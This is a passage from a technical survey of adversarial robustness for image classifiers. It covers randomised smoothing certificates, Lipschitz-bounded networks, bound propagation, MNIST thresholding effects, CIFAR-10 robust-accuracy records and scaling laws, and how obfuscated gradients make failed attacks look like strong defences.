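Let t be a noisy copy's displacement from the original image in the direction of δ. The density of the shifted cloud at that point, divided by the density of the original cloud, is

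$$\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,\|\delta\|_2-\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on t, and it is smallest where t is most negative. The worst set therefore contains every point with t below some threshold, which means that its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attack. (This is the argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) For the set to have probability p_A, the threshold has to be σΦ⁻¹(p_A). After the attack, its probability is

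$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example above, an attack of length 0.5 could reduce the correct share from 99% to 63% at worst, so the vote would still be right.

The radius matches the distance d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the earlier sections, with μ = 1 − p_A. That distance was an estimate for an ordinary network because it assumed a nearly flat boundary. The vote, however, is guaranteed not to change within this radius, because no other boundary shape lets an attacker change it with a smaller perturbation than a flat boundary does.

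*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a second derivation, which converts each class's share of the noisy copies to a z-score by applying Φ⁻¹. Moving the image by a distance r can change each z-score by at most r/σ, whatever the base classifier. The gap between the top two z-scores can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R.

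For a two-class linear classifier, the vote always agrees with the classifier itself, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. In other cases R can be far too small. Suppose the base classifier is wrong only inside a flat slab centred on the image, so it misclassifies the clean image, and 46% of the noisy copies land in the slab. The certified radius is only 0.1σ, but moving the image can't put more copies in the slab, so the vote is right everywhere.

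### Certifying from a finite sample

Cohen and colleagues estimate a deep network's class probabilities under noise, because nobody can compute them exactly. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class, then 100,000 new copies to count how often that class appears. From this count, they use a standard confidence interval to calculate p_A, a lower bound on the class's probability that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If p_A is below one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

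The number of samples limits the certified radius. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability, at 99.9% confidence, is only 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 when σ = 0.25. A million samples would raise the radius to only 1.09.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card of the time, or about 42 hours for the full test set at one noise level. Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. On ImageNet, it took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, though the system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%. The certificate rules out a different winning class but doesn't guarantee an answer, so an attacker can still prevent one by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied.

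The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image, so a few certificates in a test set of 10,000 may be wrong, but these errors hardly affect the overall certified accuracy. A measured certified accuracy of 61% on CIFAR-10 implies a true value of at least 60.8%, with 99.9% confidence, according to a formula in the same paper.

### Accuracy under noise as a limit

A larger σ scales up the radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on noisy CIFAR-10 images at each of four noise levels and used the same noise level for the vote. In 2019 they reported these certified accuracies:

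| σ | Clean accuracy of the vote | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Largest radius 100,000 samples allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, and the other declines come mostly from the noise. At σ = 1 the system could in principle certify any radius up to 3.81, but more than half of the votes are wrong even without an attack.

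Noisy accuracy sets a ceiling on these figures. An image certified at radius r must have at least a share Φ(r/σ) of its noisy copies labelled correctly, so

$$\text{certified accuracy at } r\;\le\;\frac{\text{noisy accuracy at }\sigma}{\Phi(r/\sigma)}.$$

With 66% noisy accuracy at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 can't exceed 68%. The 2019 network reached only 42%, because reaching the ceiling would require every image to have either nearly all or none of its noisy copies labelled correctly. Images with 60% or 80% of their copies labelled correctly count towards noisy accuracy but can be certified only at small radii.

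### Can random samples miss a nearby error?

Sutton and colleagues use their theorem on random sampling to criticise certification methods that rely on noise. They ask how 100,000 samples can rule out an attack if random changes can miss a boundary very close to the image.

These guarantees for the vote don't rule out an attack on the base classifier, which may still misclassify images in a small region right beside the clean image. Such a region has almost no effect on the vote, which depends only on the fraction of noisy copies that the base classifier gets wrong. The guarantees therefore don't protect someone who deploys the base classifier without the noise.

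Failing to sample any errors doesn't produce a false certificate either. If an image is 0.25 from a flat boundary, noise at σ = 8/255 almost never crosses it, so all 100,000 samples will get the same label. The certified radius is then 0.12, well short of the boundary. At σ = 0.1, about 620 of the samples will cross the boundary, yet the certified radius rises to about 0.246.

The objection is correct about how many noisy copies of an image are needed to certify a radius that is large compared with σ. Even if the network classifies every copy the same way, a radius of 2σ takes about 300 copies, 4σ takes about 220,000 and 6σ takes about 7 billion. Randomised smoothing keeps this number from growing exponentially with the number of pixels by keeping σ, rather than the total length of the noise, in proportion to the radius. The harder problem is then to classify images accurately under that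 much noise.

### Better denoisers, better certificates

The theorem allows any base classifier, including one that contains a denoiser. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained on noise. The denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 by 49 percentage points.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a public diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise and are trained on a range of noise levels. The user scales the noisy image, selects the model step that matches σ, and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. Running the full sequence of small denoising steps took far longer and gave lower accuracy, probably because the model adds details that weren't in the original.

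The denoised images went to a vision transformer with 97.9% clean accuracy. It had first trained on a large collection of other photographs, so it would be unfair to credit the denoiser with the whole improvement. The method also used more compute. At the reported speed of 825 images per second, processing 100,000 copies of one image takes about two minutes, so certifying the full test set at one noise level would take two weeks on one graphics card.

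Diffusion denoisers help less at large radii. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to errors in the estimated noise. The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimate, so heavier noise gives the classifier images less like those it was trained on. They use a PGD-like step to search for noise that causes the most harmful denoising errors, then fine-tune the classifier on the results. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also adapts the classifier to denoised images.

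The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Except in the 2024 row, each figure uses the best noise level tested for that radius.

| Year | Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cohen and colleagues, noise training | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| 2019 | Salman and colleagues, adversarial training of the vote, extra data | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.6% |
| 2020 | *Denoised Smoothing* | 56% | 41% | 19% |
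| 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, unmodified classifier | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| 2024 | *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning*, σ = 0.5 only | 64.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

At a radius of 1.0, the highest certified accuracy rose from 39.6% in 2019 to 46.6% in 2025. At the smaller radii, the 2022 figures are still the highest in the table. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier and tested only 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two points. Baselines also vary between papers, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better. For an unmodified 110-layer residual network behind a diffusion denoiser, the 2024 paper reports 30.9% at a radius of 1.0 and the 2025 paper reports 23.0%.

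Other researchers have changed how the vote works. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model as the classifier and obtains larger certified radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying nearly ten times as fast by calculating the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. Such an approximation gives a strict guarantee only if its error has a proven limit.

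### Guarantees without sampling

Brau and colleagues note that randomised smoothing requires heavy computation and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid both drawbacks. Their designers restrict every layer so that the list of class scores can't move farther than the input does. If the top score leads the next by M, no attack with an ℓ2 length below M/√2 can change the answer. One run of the network gives both the answer and this guarantee.

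An ordinary network has no such limit. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image that a standard network classifies with a margin of 10.2, yet the margin disappears within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, with 92.7% clean accuracy. Part of the improvement over older networks came from training on images generated by a diffusion model. For a smaller version of the network, these images raised certified accuracy by 6 percentage points at the smallest radius and almost 12 at the largest.

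Randomised smoothing still gives higher certified accuracy at larger radii. The fine-tuned classifier from 2022 certifies 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, and so at least as many at 0.42, where LipNeXt certifies 55.8%. Smoothing also works with transformers, whose attention layers have no fixed limit on how much they can amplify a change in their input.

Even when a certificate rests on a deterministic theorem, the program that computes it can contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that reported 98.42% certified accuracy for an MNIST network, although attacks within the certified radius succeeded on more images than that figure allows. Underestimating how much a layer can amplify a change is a common mistake, and it makes every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so rounding errors throughout the calculation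 affect its certificates.

### Why ℓ∞ budgets are harder

Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, and the changes it can certify form a ball in the ℓ2 norm. To cover an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the ball has to reach the corners of the ℓ∞ box, which are ε√n away. On CIFAR-10 the radius must be 0.43 for a budget of 2/255 and 1.74 for 8/255. A ball of radius 1.74 also contains changes that exceed the ℓ∞ budget, such as turning a black pixel white, and the vote has to withstand all of these too.

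Higher resolution doesn't increase the ℓ∞ budget that the certified radius covers. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel. If an image's width and height double, σ and the certified radius can both double, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But √n also doubles, so the ℓ∞ budget stays the same.

Bound propagation is better suited to ℓ∞ budgets. It starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel value x and calculates the range of values that each unit in the first layer can take, then does the same for every later layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is certified. The ranges quickly become too wide because the calculation treats each unit as if it could reach its extreme value independently of the others. Certified training therefore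 uses the worst scores within these ranges as its loss, which trains the network to keep them narrow.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results for CIFAR-10. IBP is the plain version of bound propagation, while SABR and STAPS combine it with attacks during training to preserve more clean accuracy.

| ℓ∞ budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
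|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | STAPS | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |

At 8/255, these networks' robust and certified accuracy differ by less than half a point, so their low scores come from actual errors rather than loose proofs. They misclassify most attacked images and about half of the clean ones. They are also small by current standards. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, which it checks with a program that splits difficult cases into smaller ones. The 35.3% is not the record at 8/255, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders.

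Randomised smoothing is competitive at the smaller budget. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers every ℓ∞ change up to 2/255. This is slightly higher than the 62.7% for STAPS, but they used a larger network and extra data, and their guarantee is probabilistic. At 8/255, smoothing does worse than STAPS. Covering every change of that size requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the 2024 classifier certifies 25.9% of images at 1.5 and fewer at 1.74.

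## What do the MNIST results establish?

On MNIST the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 that researchers use on CIFAR-10. Networks still do far better on MNIST, where the best ones classify about 95% of test images correctly under attack and proofs of robustness cover about 94%. Much of this success depends on the images being almost purely black and white, and it doesn't extend to attacks or noise that change individual pixels by more than 0.3.

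### Robust accuracy since 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on PGD attacks at ε = 0.3. It classified 98.8% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under a single run of 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 random starting points per image. Attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network were much weaker, and accuracy under them was 95.7%. Adversarial training failed on very small networks, which learned to give every image the same label.

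They then invited other researchers to attack a second network, which differed only in its random starting weights. The contest's leaderboard, *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), starts at 89.62% accuracy for PGD with 50 restarts. Over the next four years, researchers submitted twelve stronger attacks, the best of which reduced accuracy to 88.00% in August 2021. The organisers stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

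All that effort made the network misclassify only 162 more images. One of the entries, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, and it reduced accuracy to 88.25%. Since such different methods agree this closely, the network's true accuracy under attack is probably not far below 88%. Few defences of that period held up so well. In 2019 Ford and colleagues knew of no other defence whose reported robustness a third party had confirmed.

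Recent networks do better. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods on the same seven-layer network with carefully tuned settings. The table gives the results at ε = 0.3 and adds a 2026 method in the last row.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| EDAC, a refinement of adversarial training | 99.51% | 95.02% | about 0% |
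| IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| Adversarial distillation | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |

TAPS uses bound propagation for the early layers and PGD for the later ones, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other. The method in the last row, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, starts with an adversarially trained "teacher" network. It then trains a second network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, with a bound-propagation loss to keep the second network easy to certify.

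The zeros in the table reflect the difficulty of the proofs. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, so Mao and colleagues estimated the certified accuracy as roughly zero. Such verifiers split the problem into cases according to which units of the network can switch on or off within the perturbation budget, and adversarially trained networks have many such units. At ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many of these units as EDAC did.

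Certified accuracy depends on how well a network's training suits the verifier, as well as on the network's robustness. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a verifier based on linear programming certified 88% of images at ε = 0.1 for a network whose training suited it, but only 42% for a network trained with a different verifier in mind.

The certified methods are now almost tied. Adversarial distillation leads TAPS by three test images. When Mao and colleagues retuned IBP, the oldest method in the group, its certified accuracy rose from the published 93.10% to 93.80%. That gain is larger than any newer method's lead over the retuned IBP. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared methods across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy and also found less progress than earlier papers had claimed,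 especially at larger budgets.

The networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at ε = 0.3. All six were certified on 9,180 of the 10,000 test images, and none was certified on 452. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been about 6,816 and zero. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder to certify, and they saw the same pattern with other architectures and datasets.

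### Erasing the attack with a threshold

Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3. The attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, but rounding restores both. If an image contains only black and white pixels, rounding removes the attack before it reaches the rest of the network. Real MNIST images also have some grey pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes, and the attacker can still change the rounded value of those between 0.2 and 0.8.

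In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed this effect in a simple model. One class is a fixed pattern of black and white pixels, and the other is its negative. Each pixel of an example matches its class pattern with a probability slightly above one half.

Suppose each of 784 pixels matches a known pattern with probability 60%. A linear classifier can subtract the number of mismatches from the number of matches. The result averages 157 with a standard deviation of 27, so the classifier is almost always right on clean images. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the wrong direction lowers the result by 2 × 784 × ε. With ε = 0.1, the average falls to about zero. With ε = 0.3, the result falls by 470, so the classifier is almost always wrong. If the classifier rounds the pixels first, no attack with ε below 0.5 has any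 effect.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that when the matching probability is high enough, a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. With rounding, the same example also gives 99% robust accuracy for any ε below 0.5. A linear classifier without rounding needs many more examples, and when ε is above a fairly small value, no number of examples is enough. If each class is instead a pattern plus Gaussian noise, rounding doesn't help, and the number of examples any learning method needs grows roughly like √n, where n is the number of pixels.

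They also tested the idea on real digits by replacing a network's first layer with two fixed channels,

$$\max(x-\varepsilon,\,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\big(x-(1-\varepsilon),\,0\big).$$

If a later layer subtracts the second channel from the first, the result is 0 for pixel values up to ε and constant for values above 1 − ε. This removes changes of up to ε to black and white pixels but still lets the greys in between through. With this layer, a network trained only on clean images came close to the best robust accuracy of the time at ε = 0.1. The layer also greatly reduced the number of images needed for adversarial training.

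Mądry and colleagues' network learned to apply brightness thresholds without being designed to. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each had a single non-zero weight. The layer therefore passed on three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness.

When they built these features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Schmidt and colleagues succeeded at ε = 0.1, perhaps because their budget was smaller. With a threshold at 0.5, a budget of 0.1 lets an attacker flip greys between 0.4 and 0.6. A budget of 0.3 triples that range, so many more flipped pixels can reach the later layers.

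### Where random noise does more harm than an attack

Ford and colleagues tested one of the released adversarially trained networks on several kinds of random change.

| Test images | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, probability 0.2 per pixel | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise in 100 directions only, σ = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |
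| Random smooth distortions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Adversarial training multiplied the error rate under Gaussian noise by seven. A likely explanation is that the network learned a brightness threshold, which a standard network doesn't have. No attack during training raised a black pixel above 0.3, so the network could treat anything brighter as part of the digit. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 raises about 16% of black pixels above that level, which puts roughly 100 specks on a typical digit. Pepper noise sets individual pixels to an extreme value, a much larger change than the training attacks could make.

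Mądry and colleagues' own tests support this explanation. The MNIST network's robust accuracy dropped sharply when the budget slightly exceeded 0.3, and they suggest that the thresholds were tuned to exactly that value. Their CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy more gradually.

The usual relationship between accuracy under random noise and accuracy under attack doesn't hold here. The network's accuracy is 78.2% under random noise at σ = 0.3, while its counterpart from the contest has 88.00% accuracy under the strongest known attack at ε = 0.3. If the boundary were flat and the weights evenly spread, an image that withstands every change of up to 0.3 per pixel would be at a Euclidean distance of at least 8.4 from the boundary. That is 28 standard deviations of this noise, so noise would practically never cause an error.

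Thresholds instead protect a box around each image, extending 0.3 in either direction along every pixel. Although the box's corners are far from the image, its faces are only 0.3 away. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 moves about a third of the pixels beyond the faces, so practically every noisy copy lies outside the box. Adversarial training has removed most of the errors inside the box, but that is little evidence about errors in the much larger region where the noise falls.

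The noise in the fourth row of the table is restricted to the 100 directions in which MNIST images vary most. Its typical length is 3.0, compared with 8.4 for ordinary Gaussian noise at the same σ, yet it causes many more errors in both networks. It forms broad patches that can resemble parts of strokes. The adversarially trained network does better only on the smooth distortions, which shift pixels slightly.

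### Attacks in other norms

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn four black pixels completely white, and no threshold can undo that.

At first, Mądry and colleagues' network seemed very robust in this norm too, because PGD found hardly any adversarial examples even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, although changes of that size can confuse a person. PGD probably failed because of the network's thresholds. Below a threshold the output is flat, so a small change to a black pixel doesn't affect the loss, and PGD can't use the gradient to find the larger changes that would add ink. Mądry and colleagues then tried the Decision Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final classifications. They found that the network was much less robust than the PGD results had suggested, though still more robust than a standard one.

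The same flat region interferes less with an ℓ∞ test at 0.3, because an attacker within that limit can't push a black pixel past the threshold anyway. This helps explain why the ℓ∞ figure fell only slightly during the contest while the ℓ2 figure fell sharply.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the same defence using a different norm, ℓ1, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Minimising it favours large changes to a few pixels. Ford and colleagues cite the result as evidence that adversarially trained networks remain sensitive to changes slightly larger than those they were trained on.

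Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that MNIST was still far from solved. They wanted a classifier that an attacker could fool only with large changes to the image that also make sense to a person. Their classifier learns a separate distribution of images for each digit and picks the digit whose distribution best accounts for the input.

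The researchers attacked their own classifier in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and by changing as few pixels as possible. Their tests included attacks that don't use gradients and one designed around the classifier's structure. They report state-of-the-art robustness against all three kinds of change. Most of the successful attacks moved the image towards one that a person would also find ambiguous between two digits, which is how a robust classifier should fail. They also derived bounds on the classifier's robustness, but the comparison with other networks depends mainly on how strong the attacks were.

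### Other corruptions

MNIST-C, which Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer published in 2019, applies 15 corruptions, including blur, stripes and changes in brightness, to the MNIST test images. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on it without training them on any of the corruptions. For each network, they divided accuracy on the corrupted images by accuracy on the clean images.

Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and greatly reduced it on others. It helped with images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on stripes. Both kinds of training failed on changes in brightness. A threshold on pixel values would explain this failure, because brightening an image can lift its whole black background above the threshold.

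Networks with higher certified accuracy didn't consistently do better on MNIST-C, and training at ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1 usually made little difference. Certified accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a network will handle changes that the certificate doesn't cover.

### What carries over to other images

The MNIST results show that a deep network can be robust even in the worst case. The best certified network is provably robust on almost 9,400 of the 10,000 test images, with a loss of less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

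But thresholding may not work on other images. When Schmidt and colleagues added the same fixed threshold layer to CIFAR-10 networks, it made no noticeable difference. Photographs contain intermediate pixel values everywhere, so there is no gap where a threshold could be placed.

CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST even though its classes are farther apart relative to the perturbation budget. *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports that the closest training images with different labels are about 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. These appear to be ℓ∞ distances. Both exceed twice the budget, which is 0.6 on MNIST and about 0.063 on CIFAR-10, so a robust classifier can exist for the training images of each dataset. The distances don't show how difficult it is to learn one that also works on new images.

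A new defence's failure on MNIST is more informative than its success. A method that can't protect nearly black-and-white digits is unlikely to protect photographs, but one that succeeds at ε = 0.3 may only have learned to threshold the pixels. The Gaussian noise check that Ford and colleagues proposed can reveal this, and so can an ℓ2 attack that doesn't use gradients.

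## How far has robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 come, and can the figures be trusted?

On CIFAR-10, where thresholds don't help, the best networks now correctly classify about three-quarters of test images attacked at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, up from 44% for an early adversarially trained network. Several figures published in between were far too high because the attacks had failed on networks that weren't robust.

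### The record since 2017

RobustBench gives two figures for each network on its leaderboard, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured. The table uses the lowest figure. The last two networks in the table weren't on the leaderboard in April 2026, so their figures come from their developers.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
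|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (standard network) | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
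| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | Wide ResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, longer training | ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| 2026 | New final layer on the 2024 network | Wide ResNet-94-16 | 91.9% | 76.4% |

(The first number in a Wide ResNet's name is its depth in layers. The second is how many times wider it is than a basic residual network.)

Attacks make the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues misclassify about half of the images it normally gets right. For the 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues, the share is about a fifth. The 2024 network's robust accuracy is 73.71%, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network from Zekai Wang and colleagues.

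*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy for a network with 302 million parameters. (One of the paper's tables gives 74.94%, a difference of three images.) The network was trained on the same 50 million synthetic images that Zekai Wang and colleagues used, but for five times as long. Its robust accuracy was 72.17% after 2,000 passes and rose to the final figure by 10,000.

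Bunzel's tables from July 2026 still list 75.28% as the record. That figure is for MeanSparse, an addition to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and a better attack has since lowered it to 73.10%.

Robust accuracy is higher at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows much shorter changes to the image. Bunzel lists a version of MeanSparse with 87.28% robust accuracy and 95.51% clean accuracy, and Wu and colleagues report 86.06% robust accuracy for their transformer.

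### What produced the gains

Most of the recent networks use a form of adversarial training called TRADES, whose loss has separate terms for clean accuracy and for stability under attack:

$$L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL measures how much the probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one. A larger λ gives more weight to stability.

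TRADES accounts for some of the early progress. Since then, the biggest change has been in the training data. In one 2020 paper, a Wide ResNet-70-16 reached 65.87% robust accuracy when trained with extra photographs and 57.14% without them. Researchers then found that they could generate the extra images. The table gives robust accuracy for networks with 36 million and 267 million parameters.

| Synthetic images | Year | Wide ResNet-28-10 | Wide ResNet-70-16 |
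|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2021 | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million (smaller network) or 50 million (larger), from a better generator | 2023 | 67.31% | 70.69% |

The larger network is about three points better in each row. The better generator added about four points with fewer images, so image quality matters as well as the number of images.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images used to train a smaller transformer and tested it with 40-step PGD. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, it reached 56.9% robust accuracy and 77.2% clean accuracy. With only synthetic images, it reached 73.6% robust and 94.4% clean. The best mixture, nine synthetic images to one original, raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points over synthetic images alone. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, and the generators are typically trained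 on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Synthetic images help because a network overfits when its training repeats the same images thousands of times.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that more synthetic data continues to help, and that using the diffusion model's internal representations of images as a training signal brings further gains.

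All this takes a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the computation in one training step in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network. An ordinary step takes about three, because computing the gradient for the parameters takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The ten-step attack alone takes 21. The TRADES loss adds two more forward passes, and computing its gradient over both the clean and the attacked images is equivalent to another four, for a total of 27. Their record network required more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

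### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much each ingredient contributes. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on five quantities of synthetic images, from 5 million to 100 million. To these 40 runs they fitted an equation of the kind that researchers use for large language models:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

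L is the TRADES loss on the test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the part of the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the part that more images would remove. E′ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

The quality of the synthetic images affects B′ and E′. Bartoldson and colleagues measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. In terms of FID, their formulas become

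$$B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}\qquad\text{and}\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

Worse images therefore raise the loss that remains and shrink the part that more images can remove. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The researchers fitted the two quality exponents on three further sets of images, and the equation then accurately predicted the losses on two sets they had held back.

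For the record network, N is 366 million, D is 500 million (including repeats) and the best generator's FID is 1.65. The three terms are then about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which add up to a loss L of about 0.70. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which predicts an accuracy of 73.6% under 40-step PGD. Accuracy under that attack is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so the network did slightly better than predicted.

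The same equation predicts that doubling both the parameters and the images, which would take four times as much computation, would add only about 1.5 points. Perfect synthetic images, with an FID of zero, would add about four points without a larger network. Even with unlimited images and parameters, the predicted robust accuracy levels off at about 90%.

It also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. Computation is proportional to N times D, so the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB′/D^β. Because α and β are almost the same, the first two terms of the loss should then be about equal. For the 2023 network of Zekai Wang and colleagues they are roughly 0.06 and 0.11, so that network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same total computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of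 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59%, almost a point higher than the 2023 network.

### How a failed attack looks like a good defence

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction. The measured robust accuracy is then too high. A designer can cause this by accident. Rounding the pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. A random step in the network makes the gradient change from one run to the next. When a network is extremely confident, its loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In all these cases, harmful changes to the image can still exist, and an attacker who searches differently will find them.

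Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner drew attention to the problem in 2018 and called it obfuscated gradients. According to Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, they broke seven defences from a single conference that year. RobustBench lists several other networks of the period that turned out to have almost no robustness. Three of them have clean accuracies of 94%, 91% and 89%, which AutoAttack reduces to 0.26%, 0.00% and 0.28%.

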